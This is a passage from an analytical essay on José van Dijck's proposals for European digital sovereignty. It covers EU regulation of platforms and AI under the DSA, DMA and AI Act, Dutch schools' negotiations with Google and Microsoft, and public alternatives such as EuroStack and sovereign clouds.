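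Their criticism applies less to the 2019 article than to the Malmö essay, since a firewall around search would affect how Google makes money. Amsterdam's experience also suggests that a weaker party needs leverage. The council could impose rules when talks failed, and Airbnb could not offer homes in central Amsterdam without operating there. A primary school has neither advantage, because it cannot fine Google and losing one school would hardly affect the company.

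In a chapter that van Dijck and colleagues summarise in the 2025 volume, Kerssens and van Es recommend that schools act collectively, with public organisations and education technology firms, to keep control of their data and teaching. Together, schools could threaten to withdraw more business from a supplier. But if every alternative is worse for teachers, even a large group of schools may be unable to carry out that threat, and would then need a government willing to legislate.

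### Duties that add to a company's power

A successful negotiation can also strengthen a platform's hold on public debate. Helberger argues that platforms have "opinion power", the ability to influence how individuals and the public form their opinions. Newspapers have it too, but platforms know far more about their users, and newspapers, parties and governments increasingly depend on platforms to reach people. When a government makes Facebook responsible for policing harmful speech, the public gains some accountability, but the government also formally recognises the company as a governor of that speech.

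Helberger mentions that Airbnb and Uber mobilised their users against laws that would regulate them. Airbnb may therefore be able to turn a city's voters against their own government when the two negotiate.

Helberger does not measure whether the German Act increased Facebook's influence, and she says that reform of media concentration law has stalled partly for lack of adequate measurements. Her argument is also stronger for duties that require a platform to judge speech, as the German Act required of Facebook, than for duties like the 60-night deal, which required Airbnb to count bookings and gave it no say over anyone's opinions. Governments could reduce the danger by leaving contested judgements about speech to courts or other independent bodies, though these would take longer.

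Helberger wants governments to create countervailing powers by supporting independent media, regulating online political advertising and separating platforms' social infrastructure from the distribution of content. That separation resembles the firewall that van Dijck and colleagues propose for search. Van Dijck can therefore accept much of Helberger's criticism, but she would have to put as much emphasis on dispersing the companies' power as on giving them duties.

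### What "open" means

Parties can also agree on a value but mean different things by it. In the 2021 essay, van Dijck takes this warning from Plantin's research on open RAN, an open version of the radio access network (RAN), the equipment that links phones wirelessly to the rest of the network. Plantin explains that Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei control about 80 per cent of the market for this equipment. Engineers designed the open alternative in 2016, and telecom operators hoped it would lower prices and speed up innovation.

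Advocates of open RAN took openness to mean that operators would have more control over their own equipment. The American government used the word to contrast trustworthy systems with Chinese ones. In 2019, President Trump ordered a ban on Huawei and ZTE technology in American telecom networks. The government then promoted open RAN at home and abroad, with a $750 million grant scheme. Yet engineers from Chinese companies are among the main contributors to the consortia that develop it. According to van Dijck's summary of Plantin, the EU took openness in its industrial policy to mean competition between standards without direct state subsidies, although Germany put public money into open RAN.

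Google also uses the word "open" to its own advantage. In July 2018 the Commission fined the company 4.3 billion euros for forcing phone manufacturers to pre-install its apps. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that the decision favoured "proprietary systems over open platforms", an implicit reference to Apple.

Van Dijck's advice to spell out values before negotiating would help here if the parties wrote down specific conditions as well as the names of the values. A council that wants an open system should specify who may inspect the code, who may connect to the system and how the council could change supplier. Even then, the benefits may go to companies outside the negotiation. Plantin suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might gain most from open RAN, because operators would need cloud services to benefit fully from it.

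## Can Europe govern platforms and AI systems that it does not own?

Europe did not build the systems it wants to govern, which limits what its rules can do. The European Commission can fine Google but cannot rewrite its search engine, and a school can turn down a software contract but cannot redesign the product. In the 2018 Malmö essay, van Dijck already doubted that regulation would be enough. She suggested that governments also support public and non-profit platforms, for example by encouraging schools to build their own open course materials.

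By October 2025 she had expanded this into four strategies: regulate, negotiate, invest and stimulate. She presented them in a keynote in Bremen, which the media scholar Bruns (2025) summarised in *Towards a Eurostack of Sovereign Digital Infrastructures Embedding Public Values*. Regulators and negotiators try to change how the companies run their systems, while public investment and civil society projects give Europeans alternatives.

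### Regulate: fines, orders and delays

The Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges platforms to let users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess every year what risks their services create, and reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. In its view, Meta had not properly assessed this risk, which stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports. The DSA is partly self-regulation, because companies write the first assessment themselves, but the Commission can reject their assessments and punish them. The Commission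 is slow, however. It opened the proceedings in April 2024, and Meta can still reply before any final decision.

Europe can get foreign companies to change some procedures without owning them. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress 550 million euros, the largest DSA fine up to then, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products. Temu, another Chinese marketplace, was fined 200 million euros and then produced an action plan, which the Commission backed in October (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes commitments Meta has made on reporting tools and complaints.

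The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of competitors, and it must get users' consent before combining their personal data from different services. The consent rule addresses part of van Dijck's complaint that regulators ignored data flows across the ecosystem.

In July 2026 the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search still favours Alphabet's own services for comparing products and finding flights, trains and hotels. Nine years earlier, it had fined Google for favouring its shopping service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reported that the 890 million euro total also covered restrictions on developers in Google's app store. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist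 orders on nine services in EU search decision*, put the search part at 460 million euros, or 0.13 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, which is about eleven hours of revenue.

The order to stop favouring nine services should therefore matter more than the fine. But as Rijo notes, the finding does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. If users read those answers and never reach the ranked links, a fair ranking will help competitors less.

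The Commission was also preparing to apply the DMA to cloud infrastructure. In June 2026, Stan reported in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (2026) that the Commission was expected to find provisionally that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services met the gatekeeper threshold. Measures on interoperability and lock-in would follow.

Van Dijck complained in the keynote that enforcement is often underfunded and that corporate lobbying threatens it. American trade policy also threatens enforcement. Van Dijck and Meijer recall in *Towards a collective digital autonomy for Dutch universities* (2025) that in September 2025 President Trump threatened higher tariffs in response to a fine on Google's advertising business. The Commission still issued the July 2026 fine while new American tariffs were looming, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming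 new US tariffs* (2026), but it is unclear whether the threat made the fine smaller.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones and requires transparency for others, with separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but Parliament and the Council postponed them that summer, to December 2027 for uses such as education and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they did so partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need. By October, the bodies had published one of these standards.

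The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presents the changes as a way to help with compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved them later that month. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they mainly gave Brussels more time. The delay has a real effect on schools, because the Act treats software that evaluates pupils' learning as high-risk. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed loosening parts of the GDPR, including the conditions for using personal data to develop AI.

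### Negotiate: Google, Microsoft and Dutch schools

Dutch schools and universities got concessions from Google by combining negotiation with legal pressure. In 2021 consultants reviewing the privacy risks of Google's education software found that Google decided for itself how to use much of the data on users' activity. Under the GDPR, a school is responsible for its pupils' data and the supplier should follow the school's instructions. The Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using the software before the next school year unless Google solved the problems. That summer Google agreed to new terms with SIVON and SURF, which buy technology collectively for Dutch schools and universities.

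The Dutch government had obtained comparable changes from Microsoft in 2019, after an assessment of the data that Office collected about individual users. The schools bargained with Google as a group and could also point out that they might break the law if they kept using the product.

According to Bruns's notes, van Dijck made a stronger claim, that the Dutch state had recently won a court case against Google, Microsoft and Zoom over student data. This is probably a mistake. The known concessions came from privacy assessments and contract talks, and van Dijck mentions no court ruling when she discusses these companies again in her 2026 lecture on education. Bruns wrote the notes as a live blog, so the error may not be van Dijck's.

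The new terms limited what Google could do with pupils' data, but the schools still depended on Google. Van Dijck and Meijer, a scholar of public management, warn that suppliers may offer just enough control to satisfy universities' basic demands and keep them as customers. Suppliers can also add functions after signing the contract, and the parties then have to assess the product again.

In 2024, for example, SURF assessed Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for the universities and advised them not to use it for the time being because of privacy risks. Van Dijck (2026) reports in *Digitale autonomie en het onderwijs in tijden van AI en Big Tech* that by the following year SURF was advising restraint, mainly because Copilot could produce inaccurate personal data. This warning was milder, and Microsoft was meanwhile building Copilot into software the universities already used.

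### AI inside the software that schools already have

Van Dijck developed her argument about AI after the 2020 article, which barely mentions AI. In *Europe has lost its digital sovereignty, and here's how to reclaim it* (2025), an interview with the Royal Netherlands Academy (KNAW), she says that technology companies could train AI on the data institutions store in the companies' clouds unless the law protects it. The companies then build the resulting tools into standard software and charge for them. Microsoft and Google promise institutional customers that they will not train general models on customers' documents without permission. Van Dijck would reply that a university cannot check whether they keep this promise, because the companies keep their algorithms and business models secret.

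Van Dijck's 2026 Kohnstamm lecture, an annual Dutch lecture on education, begins with a newspaper letter from Charlotte, a fourteen-year-old who wants ChatGPT banned for minors because her classmates no longer think for themselves. Van Dijck uses the complaint to distinguish several kinds of autonomy. Pupils have individual autonomy when they learn to find, judge and use information themselves. Teachers have professional autonomy when their own judgement guides learning. A school has institutional autonomy if it controls its curriculum and choice of tools, and infrastructural autonomy if it has a say over its digital systems and over where its data are stored and who can see them.

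She gives an example of each kind of loss. A pupil assigned to review a performance uploaded a video of it to ChatGPT, which wrote the review. The teacher concluded that he was now grading how well pupils handled AI rather than their work. A computing teacher at a vocational college felt that he was training "Microsoft service mechanics". At California State University, which has almost half a million students, free accounts encourage students and staff to build their own tools on a company's AI, which makes them its customers and improves its product.

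Van Dijck concludes that neither institutional nor individual autonomy can be guaranteed without infrastructural autonomy. The link to institutional autonomy is convincing. If a chatbot comes with a school's email and word processor, a school that wants to keep it out of lessons depends on the supplier for a way to switch it off.

The link to individual autonomy is weaker. Charlotte's classmates could avoid thinking just as easily with a publicly owned chatbot. Van Dijck reports that most Utrecht students surveyed used tools such as ChatGPT, usually through personal accounts. A university could therefore own all its systems and still have no influence over this use. She advises teaching pupils to work without AI and explaining why whenever a lesson uses it. This addresses the problem more directly and can start before new infrastructure is built.

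She also objects that nobody outside the companies knows what data their models were trained on. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a university will not be able to tell from a summary whether its own documents were included.

### The court's email and the CLOUD Act

Since Trump's return to office, van Dijck has put more weight on the risk that the American government could use American companies against European institutions. She says in the lecture that the International Criminal Court lost its Microsoft services because it had decided to prosecute Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, although it acknowledges that an official under American sanctions, the prosecutor Karim Khan, was disconnected from them.

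Van Dijck and Meijer themselves report that the court later ended its contract with Microsoft and moved to openDesk, open-source software from a German public organisation, which suggests that Microsoft had not already withdrawn its service. Even the narrower version supports van Dijck's concern, since American sanctions reached a court official's work email in the Netherlands. Judges at the court have also lost personal access to American digital services, as one of them, Nicolas Guillou, has described.

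In the KNAW interview, van Dijck overstates the reach of the American CLOUD Act when she says it gives the US government access to all data in American cloud services, even on servers in Europe. The 2018 Act made clear that a company under American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored, but only in response to a legal demand such as a warrant. Investigators normally need a judge to find probable cause before they can read the contents of someone's emails. The company can ask a court to cancel some demands that conflict with foreign law.

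She then links the CLOUD Act to a "kill switch" that could deny Europeans access to their own data. But the Act concerns disclosure and gives the government no power to shut off a service. The danger of a shutdown comes mainly from sanctions, as in Khan's case. A university needs different protections against disclosure and shutdown. Encryption with keys that only the university holds can protect stored files from disclosure, but it doesn't help if the supplier closes the account. To keep access to its files in that case, the university needs a copy elsewhere and software that can open it.

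### Invest and stimulate: from course materials to a EuroStack

In the Malmö essay, van Dijck gave Europe's public alternatives only a few sentences. Six years later she contributed to *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (Bria, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a study for two centre-left foundations that called for a whole set of such alternatives. This "EuroStack" would be a European infrastructure that included chips, cloud computing, data and AI. According to the study, Europe imports over 80 per cent of its digital products and services.

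Van Dijck's chapter, written with Fabian Ferrari and Antal van den Bosch, focuses on the terms of public spending. The EU had allocated 2.1 billion euros to "AI factories", mainly to upgrade nine supercomputers so that start-ups and researchers could train models on them. Because Big Tech companies spend vastly more, van Dijck and her colleagues consider it unsound to compete with them on money alone. They propose "conditional computing", in which anyone who sells hardware to a public project or uses its computers must accept conditions on matters such as openness, privacy and energy use.

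Their best example is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower and supports open-source software. Its processors come from AMD, an American company, so the buyers got openness and clean energy without European ownership. Their cautionary example is the French company Mistral, which experimented on Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer, and later trained its model on the American cloud service CoreWeave. Conditions on access to Leonardo could have required Mistral to give something back, but it might then have moved to CoreWeave sooner.

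Universities have tried to act for themselves. In 2019 the heads of the Dutch universities warned publicly about dependence on Big Tech, and van Dijck signed the warning. But by 2023 nearly three-quarters of the universities had moved to American clouds. Van Dijck later helped initiate an open letter to university administrators, which more than 2,500 employees signed in the spring of 2025. In January 2026 a national committee began work on a joint strategy.

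The projects she cites are small. About 70 researchers have been testing Nextcloud, German open-source software for storing and sharing files, which more than fifty German universities already use. SURF, the research organisation TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute are building GPT-NL, a Dutch language model trained on lawfully obtained data. SURF is also developing a layer of software between universities and AI models, so that universities can choose among chatbots instead of taking the one that comes with Microsoft's or Google's package. This could strengthen their bargaining position more than a single Dutch model would, because it would make changing supplier easier whichever model turned out best.

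In the keynote, Van Dijck says civil society's role is to promote and test alternatives to Big Tech's tools. She expects some of these to fail and accepts that they may never completely replace the large platforms, but they can still show users another way of working.

### Cost, private capital and "sovereign" clouds

Van Dijck and Meijer acknowledge that alternatives take money, time and expertise, and that users may find them less convenient. They cite Jitsi, an open-source video service that SURF was developing in 2019. When the pandemic came, universities dropped it for Teams, Meet and Zoom, supposedly because it was harder to use. Universities that already pay for a Microsoft or Google package are also reluctant to pay SURF for a similar service, and without enough customers SURF cannot improve its service.

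Public values answer part of this objection. A university does not need the most capable AI model to store exam papers or schedule lectures, so a public service can be worth having without matching Big Tech. But a commitment to privacy does not make video calls reliable. Van Dijck and Meijer accept that shared values must lead to shared choices, which in practice means that universities give up some freedom over what they buy.

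Public money also does not prevent ownership from changing hands. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue that Brussels relies on the market's own tools: subsidised computing centres, more venture capital and lighter regulation. They don't see how these would change the incentives in a market where Nvidia buys the model platform Hugging Face and the German translation company DeepL partners with Amazon's cloud. If models become cheap and interchangeable, they add, Europe may depend on whoever owns the hardware.

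Van Dijck's insistence on public values answers this objection best, because conditional funding targets what companies do with public support. Kaltheuner and Saari likewise want large buyers to demand the ability to switch suppliers. But neither proposal removes Europe's dependence on American chips, and funding conditions bind only the companies that want the money.

American companies have begun to sell "sovereign" clouds, which keep European customers' data in Europe and give them more control over it. These could meet many of van Dijck's conditions, since she and Meijer define digital autonomy by control rather than location. But an American parent company may still have to obey orders from US authorities. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities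 without France's consent, though he said this had never happened. A list of public values does not settle how much of that risk a hospital or university should accept. The institution would have to judge how sensitive its data are and how long it could work without the service.

European ownership would reduce the legal risk, but van Dijck and Meijer do not want universities to swap one dependence for another. They welcome new European cloud companies such as Stackit, provided universities write their values into the contracts. Stackit belongs to the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and universities would need the same open standards and exit terms from it as from Microsoft.
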